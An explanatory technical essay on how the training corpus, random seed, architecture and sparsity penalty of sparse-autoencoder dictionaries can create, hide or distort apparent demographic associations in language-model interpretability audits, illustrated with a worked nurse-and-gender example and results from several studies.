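The latent in Gemma that responds to both "African American" and "cocaine" may reflect an association in Gemma, or it may be a product of the dictionary. A dictionary has its own training corpus and random starting weights, and its architecture determines which latents can be active together. Any of these can give the dictionary a skew that the base model lacks, or hide one that the model has.

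### The dictionary corpus

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, a post on whether dictionaries recover the directions a model uses, interpretability researcher Heimersheim separates two problems. First, if the dictionary corpus lacks a concept, the dictionary will have no latent for it, even if the model uses the concept. Heimersheim does not object to this, because the model's direction still exists and could be found with other text. Second, a dictionary can contain latents that appear only because a concept is common in its corpus, although the model does not use the concept. Heimersheim does object to these. For example, if a model learns from the Pile with Wikipedia removed and its dictionary then trains on text that includes Wikipedia, Heimersheim expects the dictionary to gain a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, which the model never had a reason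 to learn.

An audit of bias can miss a bias in the model because the dictionary lacks a latent for it, or can attribute a bias in the text to the model because a latent only describes the corpus.

An experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, shows how a concept goes missing. Researchers trained two dictionaries on the model's activations, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. One corpus was the Pile, which is mostly web text and documents, and the other was LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary explained more of the variance on its own kind of text:

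| Dictionary corpus | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys-Chat-1M | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

If chats and web pages were two groups of people, these differences of five to seven points would be coverage gaps. The dictionary's training corpus would clearly be the cause, because the base model is the same in both rows and the gap changes direction when the corpus changes.

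The researchers then took one direction that they already knew the model used, the "refusal direction". It is the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average at the end of harmless ones. They chose the $k$ latents that contributed most to this difference and fitted coefficients $c_i$ to bring the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert r-\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i d_i\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

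as low as possible, where $r$ is the refusal direction and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. Its closest latent seemed to respond to harm in general, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

The training corpus mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The researchers used one small model and trained only one dictionary for each combination of model version and corpus, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

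A poorly matched corpus might also explain why Tripathy and Buckmann found no latent with a racial meaning in Gemma-3. Mortgage applications are probably rare in a general corpus, just as harmful requests are rare in the Pile. Training a dictionary of the same size on loan applications would test this.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* examines how much the corpus matters compared with other choices, using 73 dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small. It compares pairs of dictionaries and counts a latent in one as common to both if the other has a latent that writes in nearly the same direction.

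| What differed between the two dictionaries | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 6–29% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Architecture (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 43–60% |
| Random seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Random seed, with 3,072 latents | 71–83% |
| Width, looking for the smaller dictionary's latents in the larger | 73–89% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are variants of the dictionaries described earlier. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

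The lowest figures for the corpus involve TinyStories, an extreme choice because it is a collection of simple, synthetic stories. But even dictionaries trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, had only 29% of latents in common. The experiments cover one small model, mostly at one layer, and the matching method let several latents share a counterpart, which inflates all the percentages. The experiments also can't separate Heimersheim's two problems, because a latent that appears with only one corpus could describe a concept that the model uses and the other corpus lacks, or it could describe just the corpus.

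The amount of training text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so checking only the reconstruction error would not show that most latents were still unsettled.

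Ghosh and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing which activations to keep. Random sampling preserves how often each kind of activation occurs. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks activations unlike those already chosen, which gives unusual ones more weight. Random sampling generally gave better reconstruction, while farthest-point sampling gave latents with better-scoring labels in 79% of comparisons. Two teams using the same documents could therefore train on effectively different data.

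A latent can also represent a concept in some kinds of text and miss it in others. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 dictionaries that indicate whether a question is answerable, then tested them on questions from other domains. There, the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than a probe on the raw activations, although the probes did better within a single domain. Similarly, a "gender" latent that works on biographies may fail on medical notes. If it shows no association gap in the notes, the reason could be that it doesn't detect gender there.

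### Reconstruction by language and by group

No published study seems to report a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error by demographic group or by dialect. The closest evidence concerns languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares two sets of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on equal shares of Wikipedia in 21 languages. Both sets used the same architecture and training settings, and each dictionary was trained on about 123 million tokens. When the researchers used the dictionaries to switch the language of the model's output, the multilingual set did better on every measure for Gemma. The gains for Llama were smaller.

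They also measured how well different representations separate languages. For each language, they took the average activity on its text and subtracted the average on all the others, then computed the correlations between the resulting vectors. Separability is one minus the share of variance along the vectors' main common direction, so it is near zero when the languages look almost alike and rises as they become more distinct.

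Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, had lower language separability than the raw activations at every layer. The researchers suspect both the dictionaries' English-heavy training corpus and their architecture, but this comparison can't show how much each contributes. This also affects the earlier study by Tumurchuluun and colleagues, who used Llama Scope to look for stereotypes in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. If they found fewer or weaker latents in Turkish, for example, the dictionary could be responsible.

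*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning in language models, reports reconstruction error, which the measurements above do not include. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean squared error on the same task was 0.136 in English and 0.798 in Chinese. These errors were about 0.04% of the variance in English and 0.35% in Chinese, so the dictionaries reconstructed nearly all of the variance in both languages.

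These numbers are weak evidence of how a shared dictionary would treat the two languages, because the researchers appear to have trained a separate dictionary for each. Each dictionary also had 114,688 latents but at most about 420,000 training tokens, or fewer than four per latent, so it may have partly memorized its training examples.

The nearest precedent for groups of people, *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy* (2024), used a simpler method, principal component analysis, which compresses vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. When the researchers represented each text by the average of its word vectors, reconstruction error was consistently higher for one of two ethnicity groups. When they instead used the most extreme value in each dimension, the errors for the two groups were similar, and there was no clear gap by gender.

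So a method that only tries to reconstruct its input can do so less accurately for one group, even without group labels, and the gap can depend on how the text is represented. The size of such gaps in sparse autoencoders is unknown. A dictionary has thousands of directions, which might reduce the gap, but it can use only a few of them at a time and may devote few latents to concepts that are rare in its corpus, as the next section explains.

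### The random seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers that depend on a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

To compare two dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the directions that latents read and once on the directions that latents write. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

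Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had poor labels, but some had good ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. The latents that were active least often tended to be unique to one seed, although some frequently active ones were too. If that pattern holds for social concepts, latents about small or seldom-mentioned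 groups will be among the least reproducible.

Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active latents. It was also higher for ReLU dictionaries with the sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. The 55% in the GPT-2 experiments above is consistent with this, since those dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov et al., 2026) tested one explanation for why the same activations can lead to different latents, using artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty of the features were free to point in different directions, while the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds found nearly all of the 80 every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more reproducible than the individual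 latents, but each dictionary divided it up differently.

An invented example shows how this could affect an association gap. Suppose a model represents gender along a unit vector $u$, positive for women and negative for men, and "nurse" along a perpendicular unit vector $v$. A text about a female nurse has the activation $u+v$, and one about a male nurse has $-u+v$. Both activations have the same component along $v$, so $G_M$ is zero.

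One dictionary might have a latent for women ($u$), one for men ($-u$) and one for nurses ($v$). It rebuilds both texts exactly, and its nurse latent has no gap. Another dictionary might instead use the directions

$$p=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{-u+v}{\sqrt2}.$$

It also rebuilds both texts exactly. But $p$ is 1.41 for the female nurse and 0 for the male one, and $q$ is the reverse. If an auditor finds $p$ first and labels it "nurse", the dictionary seems to have introduced a strong bias, although $p$ and $q$ together contain exactly what the model contains. How often the concepts occur together and the sparsity rule determine which division has the lower training loss. When the losses are close, the random seed can determine which division the dictionary learns.

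Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations will approach the same latents as one trained on all of them, but only under several conditions. One is that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. When many solutions are about equally good, as in the plane, more data won't necessarily make the two dictionaries agree.

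It is therefore hard to show with one dictionary that a model has "a biased feature". Anyone who downloads the same Gemma Scope dictionary can find Ahsan and Wallace's latent for race and cocaine, but a second dictionary for the same layer might split it into separate latents for race and drugs, or combine race with something else. Finding a similar latent at other layers of Gemma is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. The similar latent in gpt-oss-20b is better evidence, since both the model and the dictionary were different.

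Likewise, if one dictionary has no latent linking a group with crime, a dictionary trained with another seed might have one. But finding a latent repeatedly doesn't establish what it means, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Dictionaries trained on the same skewed corpus could all reproduce the same artefact. An auditor would need to vary the corpus as well as the seed, or measure the gap in the whole reconstruction, which doesn't depend on how a particular dictionary divides it among latents.

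### Random models and random dictionaries

Heimersheim worried that some latents reflect the text instead of the model. One way to check is to remove everything the model has learned by randomizing its weights, then compare dictionaries trained on the normal and randomized versions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

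A language model then labelled 100 latents from each dictionary. To score each label, the language model judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones for a latent with that label. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model tested, but the difference was clearer in the smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance in a further control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

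The comparison suggests why labels can work on an untrained model. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, and enough of that information survives its layers for a dictionary to recover the word. The dictionary could therefore have a good latent for "she" or "nurse".

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the models. They looked at how a latent's total activity is spread over different tokens and computed the entropy,

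$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity on token $t$. The entropy is zero if a latent is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads. In trained models it increased with depth. In the random copies, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A latent active only on the word "nurse" is therefore weak evidence of anything Pythia has learned, while one active on many different descriptions of nursing is more persuasive. Heap and colleagues are careful to say that dictionaries may well capture what trained models learn, and that their criticism is of the average scores.

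The same control could test for bias. If a dictionary for a random copy of the model shows an association between women and nursing, that association must come from the text or the dictionary's training. The copy's word embeddings, the vectors it starts from, would have to be random too, because trained embeddings may already connect "nurse" with "she".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. One version used fixed random directions for latents to write, and another used fixed random directions for latents to read. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the written directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents.

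The best of these versions scored close to ordinary dictionaries on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent. For changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The concepts in the detection test included people's professions, which many bias studies also examine.

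The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point has 64% of its squared length along that starting direction, and training determines the other 36%. Training the directions clearly helps on some tests, where the fully frozen versions did worse. With written directions fixed, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary dictionary. In one setting, the ordinary dictionary's reconstructions explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and about 60% for the fully frozen ones.

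But concept detection barely declined even with fixed directions. At one setting, a dictionary with random written directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands, some will track a given concept by chance. An auditor who searches a dictionary for the latent that best separates men from women should therefore expect to find a good one even if the directions are random.

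Such a latent can still carry information about the model, because it reads activations from a trained network, and a random direction will often pick up part of a genuine difference between two groups. But the experiment shows that we can't conclude the model uses a latent's direction for gender just because the latent predicts gender well. To support that conclusion, the latent would at least have to predict gender clearly better than the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size.

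### What each architecture can separate

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four architectures on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although it still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three architectures 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The features occurred independently, unlike real concepts, so the test can't show which architecture handles correlated concepts best. But it shows that a small change in the rule for choosing active latents can determine whether a dictionary finds a feature.

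Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain such differences geometrically. Each latent is active in some region of the space of activations, and the architecture limits what shape that region can have. A ReLU latent is active wherever

$$w\cdot h+b>0,$$

which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU has the same limitation. To represent a concept cleanly with one latent, these architectures need a flat boundary that separates it from everything else.

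Suppose a model represented political views along a single line from left to right, with moderates in the middle. A ReLU dictionary could have one latent that is active only for the left and another only for the right, but it could not have one only for moderates. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that includes the moderates also includes one of the two ends. An auditor could compare how the model treats the left and the right, but would not find a single "moderate" latent even if the model treated moderates differently from both.

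Hindupur and colleagues tested a similar case with clusters of points in two dimensions. They used the F1 score to measure how well a latent picked out a cluster. A latent scores 1 if it is active on every point in the cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, and at most 0.5 on a cluster that was not separable this way.

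TopK has a different weakness, because it allows the same number of active latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK dictionary explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. With $k$ at 8, it reached that level only for the 6-dimensional cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU did better because they could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

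A fixed $k$ could create a coverage gap even without a shortage of data. If texts about one group vary in more ways than texts about others, perhaps because they span several dialects or communities, more of their variation would be left in the reconstruction error. Raising $k$ might fix this, but adding more text about that group would not.

The clusters are deliberately difficult, and Hindupur and colleagues use them partly to motivate their own architecture, which does well on them. They found some of the same problems in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. ReLU and JumpReLU picked out some parts of speech less cleanly than others, and TopK needed different values of $k$ for different parts of speech. They did not test social concepts such as gender, race or religion. A language model might store these in a shape that a given architecture would miss, and training a second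 dictionary with a different architecture on the same activations is one way to check.

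## How can dictionary training strengthen a correlation?

The random seed matters most when different dictionaries have nearly the same loss. But a dictionary that mixes two correlated concepts often has a lower loss than one that separates them, and training then favours mixing whatever the seed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes a general tradeoff in which a dictionary that limits each latent to one concept must have more active latents or more reconstruction error. In the paper's toy model, how often the concepts occur together determines the best amount of mixing.

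When two concepts are correlated in the corpus used to train the dictionary, a single latent can encode that correlation even if the base model represents the concepts separately. The form the correlation takes depends largely on whether the dictionary has enough latents for both concepts.

### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a dictionary with a single latent on artificial activations built from two concepts. The concepts were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and an activation could be zero, either vector alone, or their sum. Concept 1 was present in 25% of activations, and the researchers varied how often concept 2 accompanied it.

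| Relation between the concepts | Concept 2 when 1 is present | Concept 2 when 1 is absent | What the latent represented | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | concept 1 only | not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | never | concept 1 plus about a quarter as much of concept 2 | none |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | concept 1 plus some of concept 2 | removed the mixing |
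| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | concept 1 minus some of concept 2 | none |

The mixing, called hedging, comes from minimizing squared error. If the latent represents only concept 1, the dictionary misses concept 2 completely. Adding a little of concept 2 to the latent slightly increases the error when concept 1 occurs alone, but reduces it by more when both occur together.

A sparsity penalty discourages mixing only where mixing makes the latent active more often. In the positively correlated case, a latent that includes some of concept 2 also activates when concept 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the hierarchical case, concept 2 never occurs alone, so mixing adds no activations to penalize. In the anti-correlated case, the negative component makes the latent less active, so mixing lowers the penalty.

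Gender and occupation are usually correlated without forming a hierarchy, since most women in a corpus are not nurses. If the base model has one direction for women and another for men, "nurse" will correlate positively with the first and negatively with the second. These results suggest that a strong enough penalty could remove the female component from a "nurse" latent but would leave a negative male component, so the latent would still have a lower value for men.

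Even in the independent case, the decoder's bias, the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction, contained concept 2 at a strength of 0.2, which is how often the concept occurred. Similarly, if 20% of the texts in a corpus were about women and no latent represented gender, the bias would add a slight female component to every reconstruction, including those of texts about men.

### The nurse example with one latent

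The following calculation uses the simplest setup in *Feature Hedging*, a single latent whose encoder and decoder share the same unit-length direction, with no bias vector and no sparsity penalty. The calculation itself does not appear in the paper.

In an invented corpus, 30% of the texts are about a female nurse, 10% are about a male nurse, and 60% are about neither nurses nor women. The base model represents "nurse" and "female" with the perpendicular directions $n$ and $g$. Texts about a male nurse have the activation $n$, texts about a female nurse have $n+g$, and all other texts have zero. The nurse component is 1 for both male and female nurses, so a probe along $n$ shows no association gap and $G_M$ is zero.

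The latent can point anywhere between the two directions, at an angle $t$ from $n$:

$$l = n\cos t + g\sin t.$$

It reads an activation $a$ as $l\cdot a$ and rebuilds it as $(l\cdot a)\,l$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert a\rVert^2-(l\cdot a)^2$. Training cannot change $\lVert a\rVert^2$, so the lowest average error comes from the highest average of $(l\cdot a)^2$, which is

$$P(n)\cos^2 t + P(g)\sin^2 t + 2P(\text{both})\sin t\cos t.$$

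Here $P(n)$ is the share of texts about nurses, $P(g)$ the share about women and $P(\text{both})$ the share about female nurses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2t = \frac{2P(\text{both})}{P(n)-P(g)}.$$

With $P(n)=0.4$ and $P(g)=P(\text{both})=0.3$, the right-hand side is 6 and $t$ is about 40 degrees. The best latent is $0.763n+0.646g$.

This latent has a value of 0.76 for a male nurse and 1.41 for a female nurse, although the model represents both as nurses equally strongly. By the earlier definitions this is an introduced bias, because $G_M$ is zero and $G_D$ is 0.65. Training strongly favors the mixed latent because it leaves an average squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.30 for a latent pointing exactly along $n$.

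The dictionary also reconstructs the activation for a male nurse with a female component of 0.49 that the original lacks. The reconstruction error is 42% of the activation's squared length for male nurses and less than 1% for female nurses, so the same latent creates a coverage gap.

Hedging can amplify a small gap that already exists in the model. For example, if female nurses have a nurse component of 1.1, $G_M$ is 0.1. The best latent then has a value of 0.79 for men and 1.48 for women, so $G_D$ is about 0.70.

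When the shares are reversed, so that 30% of texts are about male nurses and 10% about female nurses, the latent's reading is 0.96 for men and 1.25 for women. It is still higher for women, even though most nurses are now men, because this model represents women with the direction $g$ and men by its absence.

The result is more extreme if the model marks both genders on one axis, with $+u$ for women and $-u$ for men, as in the earlier example with two dictionaries. The best single latent is then $(n+u)/\sqrt2$ whenever women are even a slight majority of nurses. Its activation is 1.41 for women and zero for men. If men become the majority, the two values swap. With a 51% majority the loss hardly differs between directions, so real training might take a long time to reach this solution, but a small imbalance in the corpus is enough to determine which group activates the latent more strongly.

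Because the formula leaves out the bias vector, it predicts mixing even between independent concepts, which the trained dictionary did not mix. This matters little here because "female" and "nurse" are correlated in the invented corpus. In a purely linear autoencoder, a bias replaces the raw shares with variances and a covariance, and this correction changes the angle only from 40 to 43 degrees.

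Adding a second latent changes the outcome much more, because the dictionary can then represent both directions and rebuild every text exactly. Chanin and colleagues' two-latent dictionary recovered both concepts in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with a weak penalty. In the nurse example, where "female" occurs only with "nurse", a second latent removes the hedging but leads to absorption.

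### How much hedging do real dictionaries contain?

Dictionaries for language models have tens of thousands of latents or more, but the models probably represent even more concepts. One sign of this is that Claude's largest dictionary has no latents for some London boroughs.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare a real dictionary with, so Chanin and colleagues added latents to a trained dictionary and observed how the old ones changed. If an old latent had mixed in part of a concept, and a new latent now represents that concept, the old one should lose that part. They trained a dictionary with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained an unextended copy on the same tokens to separate the effect of the new latents from that of extra training.

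For each old latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the direction that it writes in the extended dictionary and in the copy. The hedging degree is

$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert-\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big).$$

The first term measures how much of the change lies along the 64 new latents, and the second measures how much lies along 64 random directions. A positive value means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than expected by chance. The metric uses only decoder directions because absorption changes a general latent's encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

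Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents and declined as width increased, but it never reached zero. The layer and L0 had less effect than width. Hedging was greater in BatchTopK dictionaries than in those with an L1 penalty on the latents' values, as expected if the penalty suppresses positive mixing.

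The random directions are a lenient control because trained latents lie where the activations vary most, and further training will tend to move the old latents within that same region. Some of the change would therefore line up with any 64 trained latents, even ones unrelated to the concepts. Latents from another dictionary would be a stricter control. This overlap would explain the failure to reach exactly zero more easily than it would explain the decline with width.

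One case shows the kind of change the metric should detect. The researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. The same result with "female" in place of "style sheet" and "nurse" in place of "rel" would be direct evidence for the effect in the calculation above, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

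Hedging could also explain the latent in Gemma that responded to both "African American" and "cocaine". If the two are correlated in the dictionary's training corpus and the dictionary lacks separate latents for them, mixing them in one latent lowers the loss. A wider dictionary for the same layer should then separate them at least partly. If it does not, the association more likely comes from Gemma.

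### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies dictionaries that have enough latents but are trained with a sparsity penalty that discourages using them together. It proves that if a specific concept always comes with a more general one, the dictionary can lower its penalty without adding error by making the general latent inactive whenever the specific one is active.

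Their proof applies directly to the nurse example, with "nurse" as the general concept and "female" as the specific one, since every woman in the invented corpus is a nurse. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| Latent | Direction it reads | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | $n-\delta g$ | $n$ |
| "female" | $g$ | $g+\delta n$ |

For a male nurse, the first latent is 1 and the second is 0. For a female nurse, the first is $1-\delta$ and the second is 1, so the reconstruction is

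$$(1-\delta)n+(g+\delta n)=n+g.$$

It is exact for every value of $\delta$, and only the penalty changes. Averaged over the corpus, the latents' values add up to

$$0.3\,(2-\delta)+0.1,$$

which falls from 0.7 with no absorption to 0.4 with full absorption. Training that lowers this sum pushes $\delta$ towards 1, at which point the "nurse" latent is inactive on every female nurse.

The proof lets the second latent's written direction grow longer as it takes on part of $n$. Many training methods fix that length at one, so the latent's value has to grow instead. The sum still falls, though only to 0.52, so the conclusion holds. The proof also compares only dictionaries of this form, so it shows that absorption beats the clean solution, but not that it is the best solution overall.

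Here are the readings of the latent that an auditor would probably label "nurse", with the squared error left in the reconstruction:

| Dictionary | Reading, male nurse | Reading, female nurse | Error, male nurse | Error, female nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, 75% of nurses female | 0.76 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| One latent, 25% of nurses female | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Two latents, full absorption | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

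The first and third rows use the same model and the same texts. With one latent, an auditor would conclude that the model associates nursing with women, but with two, the auditor would conclude that it associates nursing with men. In both cases, the base model associates nursing equally with women and men.

Checking reconstruction error would reveal nothing wrong with the third dictionary. An auditor who read the passages that most activate its "nurse" latent would see only male nurses, and might still label the latent "nurse". Only a sensitivity test would show that the latent misses three quarters of the nurses.

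The general latent stops activating for the group that has a more specific latent of its own. If a model marks women and treats men as the default, the "nurse" latent can come to activate only for nurses not marked as women. A group too rare to have its own latent would keep activating the general one, which is the opposite of what one would guess from frequency alone.

In a real corpus, "female" does not imply "nurse". Chanin and colleagues tested how strict the hierarchy has to be by letting the specific concept occur without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then activated at 0.67 when both concepts were present and 1.00 when only the general concept was, which they call partial absorption. Gender and occupation overlap far less than 95% of the time in ordinary text. A more realistic case for absorption is a word such as "actress", which implies both acting and being a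 woman. If a dictionary has a latent for "actress", its latent for the acting profession may be inactive on that word, and a search for actors using the profession latent would then find mostly men.

Partial absorption also appeared in a strict hierarchy when the researchers varied the strength of the general concept. When both concepts had strength 1.00, the general latent still had an activation of 0.22, but it was inactive when the general concept's strength was 0.75. A slight difference between groups in the model could therefore become a large one in the latent, as with the cut-offs in ReLU and TopK.

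Chanin and colleagues tested real models on spelling because the correct answer is always known. They used dense probes to identify the first letter of a word from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then searched Gemma Scope for the latent closest to each probe. None of the dictionaries performed as well as the probes. One latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

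The "short" latent, though labelled for one word, also carried general information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction as the main latent did. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe.

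They counted absorption across hundreds of dictionaries by looking for cases like this one, where the probe was right, the main latents were all inactive and one other latent was clearly responsible. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. The count is conservative because it excludes partial absorption and cases in which several latents are jointly responsible. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, so widening a dictionary to reduce hedging will tend to increase absorption.

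### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after nested Russian dolls, are a proposed remedy for absorption. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, from a larger set that includes those, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the losses at all levels.

In the nurse example, the innermost level might contain only the "nurse" latent. If that latent were inactive on women, the innermost level would reconstruct a female nurse as zero, producing a large error. This discourages absorption. But an inner level with one latent is the narrow dictionary from the hedging calculation, so the loss now favors a latent that activates more strongly for women.

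In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues show that the two distortions can offset each other, because hedging adds some of the specific concept to what the general latent reads and absorption subtracts it. They multiply the loss at each level $m$ by a weight $\beta_m$:

$$L=\sum_m \beta_m\left(\lVert h-\hat h_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the latents up to level $m$ and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. With every weight at one, this is an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary. With every weight except the outermost at zero, it is an ordinary dictionary without levels.

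In a test with one general concept and three specific ones, each present in 15% of the cases where the general one was, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the specific concepts' rates were changed to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the general latent still contained a little of the most common specific concept and subtracted a little of the rarest.

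For groups of people, this imbalance matters more than the average quality of the result. If the three specific concepts were three ethnic groups within an occupation, the occupation latent would activate slightly too strongly for the largest group and slightly too weakly for the smallest. The errors in the toy model are small, but they favour the majority, and adjusting the weight to reduce the error for one group would increase it for another. The researchers suggest that a separate weight for each latent might work better.

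They also trained balanced dictionaries with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma-2-2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. Dictionaries that gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary and the Matryoshka dictionary on several tests, including one for detecting a concept with a single latent. Results went the other way on a test that trains a probe on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, then measures how far switching off a few latents removes the unwanted property. Scores on this test rose as the inner levels gained weight, which the researchers could not fully explain.

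That benchmark is the closest the work on hedging and absorption comes to studying demographic groups. It gives one overall score for how separable the properties are and doesn't compare how strongly a "nurse" latent activates for men and for women. None of the papers behind these mechanisms measures an association gap or a coverage gap for a demographic attribute in a real language model. The evidence from real models concerns first letters, HTML and parts of speech.

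### Why average loss favours common concepts

A dictionary too narrow for all the concepts in the activations must leave some out. Suppose that concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of tokens with strength $s_i$, and that the concepts lie at right angles. Leaving it out adds

$$p_i s_i^2$$

to the average squared error. A dictionary with room for $L$ concepts does best by representing the $L$ for which this product is largest. A concept present in one token in 100,000 would have to be ten times as strong as one present in one token in 1,000 to have the same claim to a latent.

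The sparsity penalty does not correct this. It applies to a latent only when the latent is active, so the penalty and the reduction in error are both proportional to $p_i$. Training therefore still favors common concepts over equally strong rare ones. More latents would help, and so would more text about the rare concept, which is one way the choice of dictionary corpus affects what the dictionary learns.

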